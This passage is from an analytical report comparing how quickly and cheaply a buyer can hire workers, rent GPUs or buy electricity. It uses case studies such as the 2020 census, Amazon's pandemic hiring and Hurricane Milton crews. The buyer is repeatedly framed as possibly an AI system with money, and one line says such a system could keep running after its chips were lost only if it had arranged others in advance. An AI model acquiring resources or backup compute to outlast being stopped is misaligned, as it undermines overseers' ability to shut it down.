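The numbers may overstate how strongly workers would respond to a simple raise. Real wages in Russia were probably falling, and some people would have looked for foreign customers anyway. Also, most of the Russians on the platform were software developers, who could start at once from home with skills they already had.

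Russians' dollar wages barely changed, falling about 0.3 percent for each 10 percent rise in the dollar. In *The Ruble Collapse in an Online Marketplace*, Horton attributes this to the size of the market. Russians were only 1.4 percent of hired workers at the start and 2.4 percent at the end, and buyers could easily hire people from other countries instead. The platform absorbed 142 more Russians a week without a visible effect on wages, but a local market for physical work, such as house painting in a small town, might have fewer than 142 workers in total.

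Ride-hailing offers a test involving physical work. In *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) followed 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017, as Uber changed fares at different times in different cities. (Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, and Horton's spouse had been one.) After a fare increase, drivers initially earned more per hour, so they worked more hours and other drivers joined them. About eight weeks after the increase, hourly earnings were roughly back to their earlier level.

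The arithmetic for a 10 percent increase goes like this:

1. Each trip pays 10 percent more at the base rate.
2. Drivers spend about 7 percent less of their working time with a passenger, because there are more of them on the road and fewer people want a ride at the higher price.
3. Surge pricing, the extra charge when cars are scarce, falls by about 2 percent on average.
4. Hourly earnings are therefore 1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98, or almost exactly what they were before.

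Passengers paid more but waited about 6 percent less, because an idle car was more likely to be nearby. Hall and colleagues point out that a market where every driver is always busy would be a disaster for passengers. A labor market can supply someone within minutes only if some workers are idle, and somebody has to pay for their idle time. Uber's passengers pay through higher fares. A buyer who wants painters or movers on call might have to pay them a retainer.

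An earlier version of the study, *Labor Market Equilibration*, describes the supply of drivers as highly elastic, most likely because drivers choose their own hours and new drivers face few barriers. Neither condition holds in most skilled trades. In a trade that takes years to qualify for, the same adjustment could also take years.

Existing drivers are less responsive than that description suggests. The NBER, an American economic research organization, summarizes randomized experiments with a national ride-hailing company in which a 10 percent raise made women at most two percentage points more likely to drive in a given week, and men about one point. Total hours still rose, especially among women. The experiments could offer raises only to people who had already signed up as drivers, so they exclude the newcomers who mattered most in the Russian case. For a buyer, this suggests a raise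 lasting a few days mostly brings more hours from people who have already signed up. Attracting new people takes longer, and they first have to hear about the raise.

### When buyers can't choose

A job can also stay open because the buyer hasn't picked anyone. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, analyzed 170,556 hourly jobs on a large platform for remote work between January 2008 and June 2010. In an average month, around 16,600 people applied for about 5,600 jobs, and buyers hired only 1,100 of them, or about one for every five jobs.

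The jobs attracted about 26 applications each, and the average buyer considered 18 workers. Early applicants were the most likely to be considered. Stanton and Thomas estimate that considering each applicant costs a buyer about $1.21 in time and effort, or about $22 for all 18. A moderate difference in workers' characteristics (one standard deviation) affected buyers' demand as much as a 38 percent difference in wages.

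Because buyers consider so few workers, those they do consider can ask for more. Stanton and Thomas estimate that workers' bids are 28 percent above their costs on average. The same worker bids about 3.6 percent less as the sixtieth applicant for a job than as one of the first ten, when there is less competition.

An AI agent can read sixty applications with almost no effort, so a buyer with one could consider every applicant, hire more often and probably push bids down a little. The agent would still have to judge whether an applicant can do the work, which is difficult from a profile alone.

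Choosiness might also explain part of the gap between the roughly 20 percent of jobs that led to a hire here and Timee's 80 percent. Businesses on Timee generally take whoever accepts the shift, without screening, which works for washing dishes but is a bad way to choose a programmer. The two platforms differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the gap this explains, but a buyer who needs physical work done can probably trade quality for speed by skipping screening.

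The data on hiring are more than fifteen years old, from before the platform recommended workers by algorithm. Stanton and Thomas checked the markups with a 2023 survey of 113 workers, who reported 23 to 38 percent, depending on how the question was worded. The markups therefore seem to have lasted, but the survey can't show whether buyers still consider only 18 people.

### Conventional hiring

Most employers still advertise a position, interview applicants and wait for the person they choose to leave another job. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey, US employers had a little under eight million openings at the end of an average month in 2024 and hired about 5.4 million people a month. Dividing openings by monthly hires gives a rough estimate of how long an opening lasts, about 1.4 months.

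The same division gives about a month for construction and for hotels and restaurants, a month and a half for manufacturing, and nearly two months for health care. Part of the difference comes from how employers hire. A site manager may hire a laborer after a phone call, while a hospital has to check a nurse's license and references.

The estimate is crude because it assumes that every new employee fills an advertised opening. Employers also hire people for jobs they never advertised, so the wait to fill an advertised job may be longer than the division suggests. Some employers give up and withdraw the opening, which has the opposite effect. Work may also start some time after the job is filled, since a new employee may first have to give two weeks' notice elsewhere. An opening may last six weeks even if someone suitable was available in the first week, because the employer was waiting for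 someone better.

Staffing firms shorten the delay by interviewing people, checking their papers and keeping a list of who is free before a client asks. A client who needs twenty packers on Thursday then doesn't have to find them one at a time. For basic warehouse or event work, a firm may promise people within a day or two. That promise is less informative than the firm's fill rate, the share of requested workers it supplies, because the firm might send only fourteen of the twenty on time.

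Timee, which Kanayama and Otani describe as an on-demand staffing service, is a useful stand-in for a staffing firm because it fills the kinds of shifts that clients often order from one. At its 80 percent fill rate, the client would get sixteen of the twenty packers on average. If the work can't start without all twenty, the client would have to order about twenty-five, and would sometimes still be short. A conventional firm might do better by phoning people until the order is full, or worse if it has few workers to call.

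### Delay and price by channel

The table combines these findings with the earlier estimates for conventional employers. It applies in ordinary times to a small buyer seeking workers with common skills.

| Channel | Delay | Price impact |
|---|---|---|
| Gig platform | Minutes for a ride, typically hours or days for an errand or shift; about 80% of Timee shifts found a worker | Prices hardly rose when demand doubled on TaskRabbit |
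| Independent contractor | Depends on how far ahead the contractor is booked; no good average | Unmeasured; the contractor prices each job separately |
| Staffing firm | Perhaps a day or two for basic shifts, longer for skilled people | Unmeasured; the client pays the firm's fee on top of wages |
| Direct hire | About one month in construction and nearly two in health care, plus any notice period | Pay rises of roughly 2.5% to 10% to get 10% more staff |

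The price impacts of gig platforms and direct hire are not directly comparable. The TaskRabbit result describes a whole market with more buyers in it, and the figure for direct hire describes one employer that tries to grow by raising pay. A direct employer that advertised more widely might grow without any raise. (A single buyer who suddenly wants thousands of people is a different case again.)

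The biggest gap is in the skilled trades. None of these figures measures how long a buyer would wait for an electrician, a plumber, a welder, a crane operator or a lineworker, or how much pay would rise if the buyer wanted fifty of them. The bureau's survey doesn't help much because it sorts jobs by industry, so an electrician and the person who sweeps the site both count as construction. The wait is probably longer than the average for construction, and the rise in pay is probably larger. Newcomers supplied most of the extra labor when the ruble fell, but a licensed trade can't take in newcomers in a few weeks. Someone who wants more electricians this month has to persuade people who already have work, like the forty booked painters who wanted $60, to work longer hours or leave another job.

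## What happened when many workers were needed at once

The gig platform studies mostly show what happens when many small buyers each want a little more work done, but some buyers want far more at once. In 2020, the US Census Bureau and Amazon each hired hundreds of thousands of people within months. In 2024, Florida's utilities assembled more than 50,000 workers in a few days for a hurricane. The companies behind new data centers are now bidding for electricians across the United States.

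### The 2020 census

Every ten years the Census Bureau needs a large workforce for a few months, mainly to visit households that haven't returned their forms. It began looking for about 500,000 people in October 2019, at $13.50 to $30 an hour depending on the area, according to its *2020 Census Nationwide Recruitment Campaign Gets Underway* (2019). It planned to start selecting them in January, train them in March and April, and start sending them out in May. The job required no license.

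Unemployment was low, and recruiting was hard. In January the Census Bureau (2020) said that everywhere except Puerto Rico still needed more applicants, and it invited people with jobs to apply for evening and weekend work. The bureau had already run short of workers in some areas in 2019, when it sent out a smaller workforce to check addresses. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau filled the gaps with workers from well outside those areas, sometimes from another state. The bureau then raised its wage rates for the next round.

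The pandemic stopped most field work in March 2020 and pushed unemployment from about 3.5 percent in February to nearly 15 percent in April. The Census Bureau started hiring for the household visits on July 14. According to GAO's *2020 Census* (2020), it had hired 309,391 people by August 18 and was planning for as many as 435,000. That was very fast, but the bureau had been collecting applications since the previous year.

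About 35 percent of the people who started training never showed up for field work. The bureau had expected 10 percent. At the higher rate, an employer who wants 300,000 people in the field would have to start training about 460,000, instead of 333,000. Fear of infection was probably one reason, so the rate might be lower in a normal year.

GAO's *Decennial Census* (2021) reports that the bureau still completed 99.93 percent of about 64 million cases by mid-October, at a cost of nearly $1.43 billion, or roughly $22 a case. A completed case didn't always include an interview with the household, because a neighbor could answer for it, and after one visit the bureau could use tax records instead. The bureau also spent $98.4 million on awards, mostly to keep people working more hours, and sent about 26,000 workers to areas that had fallen behind. In Shreveport, Louisiana, which had been through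 a hurricane, 6.5 percent of the cases stayed open despite the work of more than 1,200 traveling workers.

The bureau gained some of this speed by training and checking workers less. It cut in-person training from two days to two hours and moved most of the rest online. Nearly 8,000 people failed the final training test and kept working without the supervised visit that was supposed to follow. Many temporary workers got only a fingerprint and identity check, according to an inspector general's review that Government Executive (2022) covered. In a sample of these workers, 15 percent had something in their record that called for a closer look, such as a criminal charge or a recent firing, and half of those never had a proper review.

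The Census Bureau hired about 523,000 people in all from nearly 3.1 million applications, according to its *2020 Census Operational Assessment Report*. The number working at one time peaked at nearly 300,000 in the busiest week, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023).

### Amazon in 2020

Amazon had much less notice. By mid-March 2020, some items were out of stock and some deliveries were taking longer than usual (World Economic Forum, *Amazon is hiring 100,000 workers to cope with coronavirus demand*, 2020). Amazon announced 100,000 new warehouse and delivery jobs and added $2 an hour to its US minimum of $15, at first only through April. It aimed the offer at people who had lost work in restaurants, hotels and travel. Four weeks later, it had filled all 100,000 jobs and wanted another 75,000 people (Morris, *Amazon adding another 75,000 jobs*, 2020).

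A raise from $15 to $17 is about 13 percent, and 100,000 people were also about 13 percent of Amazon's worldwide workforce at the end of 2019. These figures imply a labor supply elasticity of about 1, at the low end of the estimates for ordinary employers. This estimate is unreliable because millions of people had just lost their jobs, which made hiring easier, while the risk of catching the virus at work made it harder. The raise also went to existing workers, which helps explain why Amazon expected to spend the more than $500 million on higher wages reported in Lincoln Daily News' *Amazon to add 75,000 jobs as online orders surge during lockdowns*.

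The biggest wave came from July to September, when Amazon added 248,500 people, or about 2,700 a day, GeekWire reported. Amazon (2020) still gave $15 as its US minimum wage in its results for that quarter, so it seems to have hired them without raising that minimum again, though it also paid bonuses. Over the year, it grew from 798,000 employees to 1,298,000, according to GeekWire's comparison of its annual filings. *The New York Times*, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Amazing Amazon* (2020), said the closest comparison was wartime hiring by whole industries, such as shipbuilding. The newspaper also noted that such totals leave out about 500,000 delivery drivers who worked for contractors, and everyone Amazon hired to replace people who quit.

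Amazon later said that it had hired more than 400,000 people who had lost their jobs or been furloughed because of the pandemic. That equals about four-fifths of the growth in its workforce that year, but a smaller share of everyone it hired, since some recruits replaced people who quit. Amazon made the claim on a page about its contribution to the economic recovery, so it had a reason to report a large number, but the figure could be roughly right because so many people were out of work.

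### Power crews after Hurricane Milton

Milton became a named storm on October 5, 2024, and reached Florida on October 9. By then, according to the Department of Energy (2024), utilities had stationed more than 50,000 workers from Canada and at least 42 US states in or near Florida. Power outages peaked at 3.4 million customers on October 10. They fell to just under a million three days later and to 69,000 by October 16, a 98 percent drop in six days.

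Not all of these workers were skilled. About 8,700 people came to help Florida's electric cooperatives, most of them in contract crews. They included tree cutters and support staff, according to NRECA's *Florida Co-ops Wrap Up Power Restoration Efforts After Hurricane Milton*. The lineworkers, who repair the cables, usually train for three years or more. Their median pay in 2024 was a little over $90,000 a year before overtime, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Crews from an Oklahoma utility worked 16-hour shifts, according to OK Energy Today's *OGE crews wrap up rebuilding and recovery efforts in Florida* (2024).

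More people would not have solved every problem. The day after the storm came ashore, the Department of Energy noted that crews can't work in heavy flooding or in winds above 30 miles an hour. Specialists also mattered out of proportion to their numbers. Duke Energy Florida was worried about its underground lines and asked for people who could repair them, and the Oklahoma utility sent fourteen.

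The lineworkers who responded to Milton were already in the trade before the storm. Hurricane Helene had hit the southeastern states two weeks earlier, and nearly 50,000 workers had gone there too, in what the American Public Power Association described as one of the largest mobilizations of its kind. Many people must have worked on both storms. If the storms had come in the same week, the utilities would probably have had to split one workforce between them.

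### Electricians for data centers

The US construction industry needs to attract 349,000 "net new workers" in 2026, according to Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), an association of construction firms. This is the number that comes up most often in discussions of the data center boom. Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026) reports this estimate and one of 456,000 for 2027.

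ABC's figure is a poor measure of a shortage of electricians because it covers all of construction, including roofers and road crews. ABC calculates it by assuming that every extra $1 billion of construction spending requires about 3,450 additional workers, and adjusting for job openings, unemployment and retirements. Most of the workers in the 2026 estimate would replace people who retire. The estimate has also been falling while the boom has grown. It was 439,000 for 2025 and more than half a million in each of the two years before that, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. ABC also has an interest in the subject, since its members benefit when more people train for the trades.

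Pay is better evidence. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG analyzed federal data and found that pay at electrical contractors who work on commercial and industrial buildings rose 6.7 percent in the year to early 2026, compared with 2.6 percent at contractors who wire homes. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* that this was the widest gap since at least 2000. In the twelve states where developers were building the most data centers, weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose nearly 7 percent a year for two years, while pay across all American industries rose about 4 percent a year. Over the two years, these workers' pay rose about 6 percent relative to pay across all industries. Since these are weekly figures, some of the gain may come from longer hours. KPMG sells advice to companies that worry about such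 costs, but anyone can check its numbers against the public data.

Near a large site the premium can be much bigger. In Abilene, Texas, master electrician Scotty Wristen told CNBC that data centers pay at least triple what Wristen can offer, and that a local company lost 42 workers in one day. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) retells the story and warns that the comparison rests on one person's account. An employer who is losing staff has some reason to call the competition unbeatable, but the claim isn't absurd. Ken Simonson, chief economist at the Associated General Contractors of America, another industry association, told Osmonbekov that developers pay overtime and cover travel, meals and housing to bring in workers from other parts of the country. Simonson thinks these costs are minor next to what a developer expects to earn by opening sooner.

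Wages can also understate a shortage. KPMG found that when immigration enforcement shrank the construction workforce between 2008 and 2013, the affected counties built fewer homes and new-home prices rose 12 to 17 percent within three years, but construction wages didn't rise. This may be because electricians have less to do when laborers are missing from the same site.

In the year through November 2026, contractors in the trades that serve data centers, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs, while those that work on houses lost 27,800. Even if everyone who left housing took one of the new jobs, about 52,800 of those jobs would still have gone to people from elsewhere. The figures don't show how many of the recruits were licensed electricians and how many were helpers or office staff.

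In a September survey by the National Association of Home Builders, an industry group, 47 percent of homebuilders, averaged over nine trades, reported a shortage of workers. That is more than during the boom of 2004 to 2006, when builders were starting far more homes. Data centers probably explain part of the shortage. Simonson doubts that they are the main cause of the slump in homebuilding, and attributes most of it to high mortgage rates and house prices.

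The four surges compare roughly like this.

| Surge | Workers sought and found | Time | Pay | Training or license | What fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census household visits, 2020 | Up to 435,000 sought; 309,391 hired by August 18 | Five weeks, after months of recruiting | $13.50 to $30 an hour, plus awards | Short course, mostly online; no license | 35% of trainees never started; weak checks on staff |
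| Amazon, 2020 | First 100,000 jobs all filled; 500,000 more employees by year's end | Four weeks for the first 100,000 | At least $15 an hour, plus $2 in the spring | Little; no license for warehouse work | Stock and deliveries in the first weeks |
| Hurricane Milton, 2024 | More than 50,000 found | Days | Over $90,000 a year for a typical lineworker, before overtime | Three years or more for lineworkers | Access to flooded areas; underground specialists |
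| Data centers, 2025–26 | No reliable count sought; 80,600 jobs added, including other commercial work | One year | Up 6.7% in a year for electrical contractors' staff; reportedly triple in Abilene | Four or five years for electricians | Crews for homebuilders and other local employers |

### Moving workers and adding them

There is fairly good evidence that an employer can find hundreds of thousands of people for simple work in a few months. Skilled workers can travel as quickly as anyone else, and 50,000 people, many of them highly skilled, reached Florida in days. Increasing the number of skilled workers is slower because they have to be trained.

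Amazon and the census mostly added labor to the economy, because many of their recruits would otherwise have been out of work or at home in the evening. Milton's crews left other work, and their home utilities postponed maintenance or managed with fewer people. Data center builders are doing some of both, hiring experienced electricians away from other employers while the higher pay draws in beginners who will be fully qualified in several years.

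A single buyer may not care whether the workers it hires already had jobs. An electrician who was wiring houses last week is as useful to a data center as one who was unemployed. This starts to matter when a buyer wants a large share of the workers in a trade, or when many buyers want the same people at once.

An American electrician usually trains as an apprentice for four or five years, doing about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, and most states require a license. So someone who enters the trade because of this winter's wages will qualify around 2031. Higher pay can shorten this a little. Where the rules count only hours, an apprentice who worked 60 hours a week could finish 8,000 hours in under three years. But apprentices also need licensed electricians to supervise them, and many states limit how many each can take. If the limit is one, a hundred electricians could train a hundred apprentices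 at a time. If the apprenticeship lasts four years and starts are spread evenly, this produces at most 25 new electricians a year, and fewer after dropouts. Some of those would only replace retirees, since ABC says about a fifth of electricians are over 55.

Employers are trying several ways to find workers at once, including the schools, apprenticeships and staffing firms mentioned in *The profession AI is hitting the hardest* (Green, 2026). Meta is spending $115 million on an academy, run with ABC, that trains workers for data center sites. Schools and apprenticeships will add tradespeople, but a staffing firm that supplies a licensed electrician has usually found one who already had work.

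Contractors can also get more done with the electricians who already exist. They can have helpers pull cable and mount equipment, and save the licensed electricians for the connections and final checks. Factories can assemble parts of the wiring in advance. Instructions from an AI system might let helpers do more of the job, but would not replace a license. These methods could help a lot on a repetitive site like a data center, but less in an old house where every wall is different.

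### What the employers already had

All four employers started with more than money. The Census Bureau had 248 local offices, a chain of supervisors and software that sent each worker a list of addresses. Only about 22 percent of the office managers who answered a survey were satisfied with how the software assigned cases, but workers completed 1.92 cases an hour, more than the 1.55 the bureau had planned for. People also knew what the census was, which must have helped when a stranger with a phone knocked on the door.

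Amazon already had warehouses, and each recruit joined experienced workers who could show them what to do. A new company with the same budget in March 2020 might have found 100,000 willing people but had nowhere for them to work. Amazon was also hiring when many people were looking for work. The census offers a little evidence about hiring in a tighter labor market, because the bureau had shortages in 2019, when unemployment was low. The shortages were local, and the bureau dealt with them by moving people and paying more. This suggests that mass hiring for simple work is possible in a tight market, but slower and more expensive. It is not reliable evidence about a private company that wants half a million people.

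Florida's utilities depended on mutual assistance agreements they had made long before the storm. Under these agreements, a utility lends its crews and trucks to another at cost, partly because it may need the same help next year. An outsider who offered to pay more could not return the favor, and most utilities would be reluctant to send away the people who keep their own customers' lights on.

The data center developers come closest to a buyer with money and no workforce. They don't need to know any electricians, because they hire contractors who do. An AI system with enough funds could in principle try the same, but it would need a site, permits and a contractor willing to take it on as a client. It would also have to bid against some of the richest companies in the world.

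### The trades that build chip plants and power lines

When chips or electricity are scarce, a buyer can hire people to do some of the jobs that a robot or computer would otherwise do. This doesn't help a buyer who needs the chips or electricity itself. Producing more of either also takes workers. Electricians and pipefitters build chip plants, and lineworkers from the same pool as those who went to Florida put up new power lines. But hiring them is only one step, and it doesn't shorten the other steps in building a plant or a line.

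A shortage of tradespeople can even delay a project. Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*, writes that the staffing firm Kelly Services, which profits when employers find recruiting difficult, advises data center companies to look for workers in telecommunications and utility grid operations. A developer who follows this advice may finish the building sooner but then wait longer for the utility to connect it.

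## The same money spent on labor, chips and electricity

A fair comparison between labor and chips has to match existing workers with existing chips. Hiring a painter is like renting a chip already running in a data center, or drawing power through a working grid connection, and a buyer can do either of those at least as fast as hiring the painter. Building a chip factory is more like training an electrician, and the two take about the same time.

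### Rental compared with rental

Most AI systems run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises them from $0.43 an hour, with a one-hour minimum and a setup time of about 90 seconds. Customers can have software place the orders, so an AI system with a payment method might not have to deal with a person at all. This is a sales page, and the $0.43 price is presumably for one of the weaker chips, but hiring a painter still takes longer and costs more. Electricity is even easier to buy, since anyone with an account and a socket can use it immediately and pay later.

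Larger orders for chips are harder to fill, and the difficulty varies from month to month. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps buyers find GPUs, reports that almost none were left to rent in early 2026. When the firm looked for 64 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. The rent on one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. In July, Amazon Web Services raised its prices for reserved blocks of its most powerful Nvidia chips by 20 percent, according to the newsletter ARPU.

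By late November the shortage had turned into a glut, at least for smaller buyers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some startups had committed to more capacity than they needed. According to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, SpaceX cut the hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation, from about $15 to between $10 and $12. It was also looking for someone to rent about 50,000 H200s from early 2027. Large buyers may not have noticed much of a glut. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk as saying that rents were falling for roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters.

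Wages swing much less than chip rents. Pay at electrical contractors on commercial buildings rose 6.7 percent in a year, which was unusual, while the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent in five months. Someone planning to hire next summer can therefore be fairly sure what the workers will cost.

Hourly chip prices can also stay flat during a shortage. According to SemiAnalysis, providers usually keep their hourly rental prices fixed, so the chips run out before the price goes up. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks hourly H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, although its overall index of H100 rents slipped from $2.83 in February to $2.80 in March. A buyer who needed chips that spring would have had almost no effect on the price but could have rented almost none.

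Chips can cost much more to rent for a few months than for several years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by their annual price per megawatt of computing equipment. Contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The short contracts therefore cost roughly two to four times as much, though part of the gap may come from when the customers signed. Staffing firms also charge extra for flexibility, but their markup is rarely that large.

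Electricity is cheap, but the wires to a site limit how much it can use. American factories paid between 8 and 9 cents a kilowatt-hour on average in 2025, and shops and offices paid about 13 cents, according to the US Energy Information Administration. A new connection for a large data center often takes years, and a buyer with a supply contract still has to wait. Platts (2026), which publishes energy prices, began daily assessments of long-term solar contracts in two US grid regions in August. It counts only contracts of ten years or more. In some of these, called "virtual" contracts, the buyer and seller settle a price difference in cash and the buyer's site gets no power.

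The table uses these figures and the earlier labor estimates, some of which date from 2024. The last column is a judgment about a buyer with modest funds in late 2026.

| Measure | Hiring workers | Renting chips | Buying grid power | Easiest to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours or days for an errand; about a month for a direct hire in construction | About 90 seconds for one GPU; up to months for a large cluster | None on an existing connection; often years for a large new one | Power, then chips |
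| Price impact | Pay rises of 2.5% to 10% for a direct employer to get 10% more staff | None at a posted hourly price; reserved blocks at Amazon rose 20% in July as demand grew | None at a fixed rate of 8 to 13 cents a kilowatt-hour | Power |
| Quantity available | About 5.4 million US hires a month | One block of about 50,000 H200s on offer for early 2027 | About 500 gigawatts of average US output, limited by the wires to each site | Labor |
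| Range of tasks | 867 occupations in the US government's classification | One, computing | Whatever the buyer's machines can do | Labor |
| Checks on the buyer | Account and payment details for gig work; tax and insurance papers for direct hire | Account and payment details; typically 25% in advance on longer contracts | A service address and often a credit check; ten years or more for a long-term solar contract | Gig labor and small chip rentals, about equally |

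Labor's clearest advantage over chips and electricity is variety. A newcomer can't quickly hire for all 867 occupations, because some require licenses and skilled tradespeople are scarce. But even a tenth of those occupations would cover far more kinds of work than a chip can do, and electricity does nothing without a machine.

Chips, like labor, can be rented in small amounts, and one chip for an hour costs less than paying someone to run any errand. Labor has a clearer advantage in medium-sized orders. A buyer can hire 64 movers from several agencies and let them go at the end of the week. But 64 GPUs that train one AI model together usually need fast connections between them, so it is hard to rent them from several sellers, and most of the rental market runs on contracts of six months or more.

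Workers also live almost everywhere. A data center in Texas can answer questions for a customer in Norway, but it can't carry a box up the customer's stairs. The customer's house has electricity, but that can move the box upstairs only if there is a lift.

### Training compared with building

Training skilled workers is not obviously faster than building chip plants or power projects. An American electrician trains for four or five years. The chip manufacturer TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project finished in 2023 took nearly five years from grid connection request to first commercial output.

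Labor does have two smaller advantages. An apprentice does useful work while learning, whereas a half-built chip plant makes nothing. Training people for simple jobs, such as census visits, also takes much less time than adding a power station.

But existing chip plants keep adding to the supply. Nvidia's data center business took in $89.0 billion in the three months to July 26, 2026, up 117 percent from a year earlier, according to the consulting firm IntuitionLabs. Some of that growth comes from higher prices, but the number of chips in the world is rising fast, while the American labor force grows by less than 1 percent a year. A buyer who can wait two years will probably find many more chips to rent but hardly any more workers to hire.

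### What $10 million buys

Suppose a buyer has $10 million and each worker costs $30 an hour, including taxes, insurance and fees. Instead of hiring workers, the buyer could rent H100s at $2.74 an hour, buy electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, or buy newer chips outright.

| Purchase | Total | Over one year | In one week | Soonest arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 333,000 hours | 160 full-time workers | 8,300 people for 40 hours each | Days for simple work; a month or more for many direct hires |
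| Rented H100s | 3.65 million chip-hours | 417 chips | 21,700 chips | Minutes for a few; probably weeks for hundreds |
| Electricity | 100 million kilowatt-hours | 11.4 megawatts | 595 megawatts | At once on an existing connection; often years on a large new one |
| Owned Blackwell chips | About 96 chips, with their share of a data center | The same 96 | The same 96 | Probably a few months |

The chip rent is the least certain of these prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that price for actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found the same chip at anything from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in July. $10 million would rent 417 chips for a year at $2.74 an hour, but only 93 at $12.29. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median hourly rate for the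 newest GPUs at $5.45 in early November, which would rent about 210. TMTPost's figures for late November imply that H200s were renting for about $6.50, which is hard to reconcile with $2.74 for an H100 because the two chips are closely related.

Cape Fear Advisors quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. At that rate, $10 million buys 0.2 megawatts. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips, a Blackwell model, so the buyer would own about 96. A buyer this small would probably put the chips in someone else's data center and pay a different price. In the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that new Blackwell installations would not be ready until June or July. The wait may be shorter now that some servers are going unsold.

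The $10 million would also buy a year's electricity for about 5,500 of those chips, more than fifty times the number it could buy. Power is therefore a small part of the cost of running AI. A data center developer can easily outbid other customers for it, but offering more money does much less to speed up the connection to the grid.

None of these purchases would change national prices. Nvidia's data center business takes in $10 million about every 15 minutes. 160 workers are about one in a million employed Americans, though they could be a large share of one trade in one city.

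Spending all the money in a week would be difficult in any of the three markets. A newcomer would struggle to recruit 8,300 people in that time without standing agreements like those Florida's utilities had. Few owners would rent out 21,700 chips for a week when they could get a six-month contract. Hardly any site has the wires to take 595 megawatts, which is more than half the output of a typical nuclear reactor.

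A buyer with $50 billion would run into shortages whether it chose labor, chips or electricity. The money would pay for Huang's gigawatt or for more than a tenth of the electricity the United States generates in a year. Alternatively, it would pay about 800,000 people for a year, far more than Amazon added in 2020.

### What the prices leave out

A buyer can't store labor. If the paint is late and 160 people have nothing to do on Tuesday, the buyer still owes them $38,400 and can't use those hours on Wednesday. Rented chip-hours are also lost if unused, and so is electricity unless the buyer has a battery. But someone who owns 96 chips can switch them off and use them next month.

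Labor also leaves the buyer with nothing afterward unless the workers build something that lasts. Parcel delivery leaves no asset, even after 333,000 hours of work. The same hours on a building site could produce a row of houses, though the buyer would need more money for land and materials. Rented chips may produce a trained AI model, or only answers to questions. Owned chips remain, but they lose value. SemiAnalysis' index of H100 rents fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Workers tend to become more valuable with experience, but the employer loses that experience when they leave.

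No number of workers can replace the chips that an AI system runs on. An H100 can do close to a thousand trillion simple calculations a second. Eight billion people, each doing one calculation a second without a break, would need about 35 hours to match one second of its work. An AI system that lost its chips could run again only if it had already arranged for others, or if people were willing to arrange them after it stopped.

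## Whether strangers can be organized into larger projects

The buyer with $10 million could pay for 333,000 hours of work, but those hours produce a house only if the workers' jobs fit together. The plumber has to come before the plasterer, and both need the same drawings. Other projects need little of this coordination. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who studied volunteer projects such as Linux, argued that what they can produce is limited by how well the work divides into separate pieces, how small those pieces are, and how much it costs to put them back together, not by total cost or complexity. Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist who builds systems for organizing online workers, quotes this argument to explain why paid crowds had struggled with open-ended projects (2017).

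### Ten balloons

In December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, put up ten red weather balloons across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A senior intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. In *Time Critical Social Mobilization*, Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010) describe how their team from MIT located all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes, after recruiting almost 4,400 people in the day and a half before the start.

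It had no money to pay them all, so it promised them shares of the prize, up to $4,000 for each balloon. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) groups the scheme with the referral rewards on websites such as Dropbox. Suppose Ann signs up on the team's website and recruits Ben, who recruits Carla, who finds a balloon:

1. Carla gets $2,000 for finding it.
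2. Ben gets $1,000 for recruiting Carla.
3. Ann gets $500 for recruiting Ben.

The payments add up to $3,500, with $500 left over. In a chain of r people, the person in position k gets 4,000 / 2^(r − k + 1) dollars, so the team owes a total of 4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r) dollars, which is less than $4,000 for a chain of any length.

If the whole $4,000 had gone to the finder, people would have had a reason to keep quiet, since anyone they told could beat them to the balloon. Under the MIT rule, they could earn money from a friend's success. Pickard and colleagues prove that recruiting everyone you know is still the best choice if others do the same and no one person's recruits make up more than half of the participants. In one of their examples, two people would both expect slightly more money if neither recruited, but each does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, and the buyer benefits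 from this competition.

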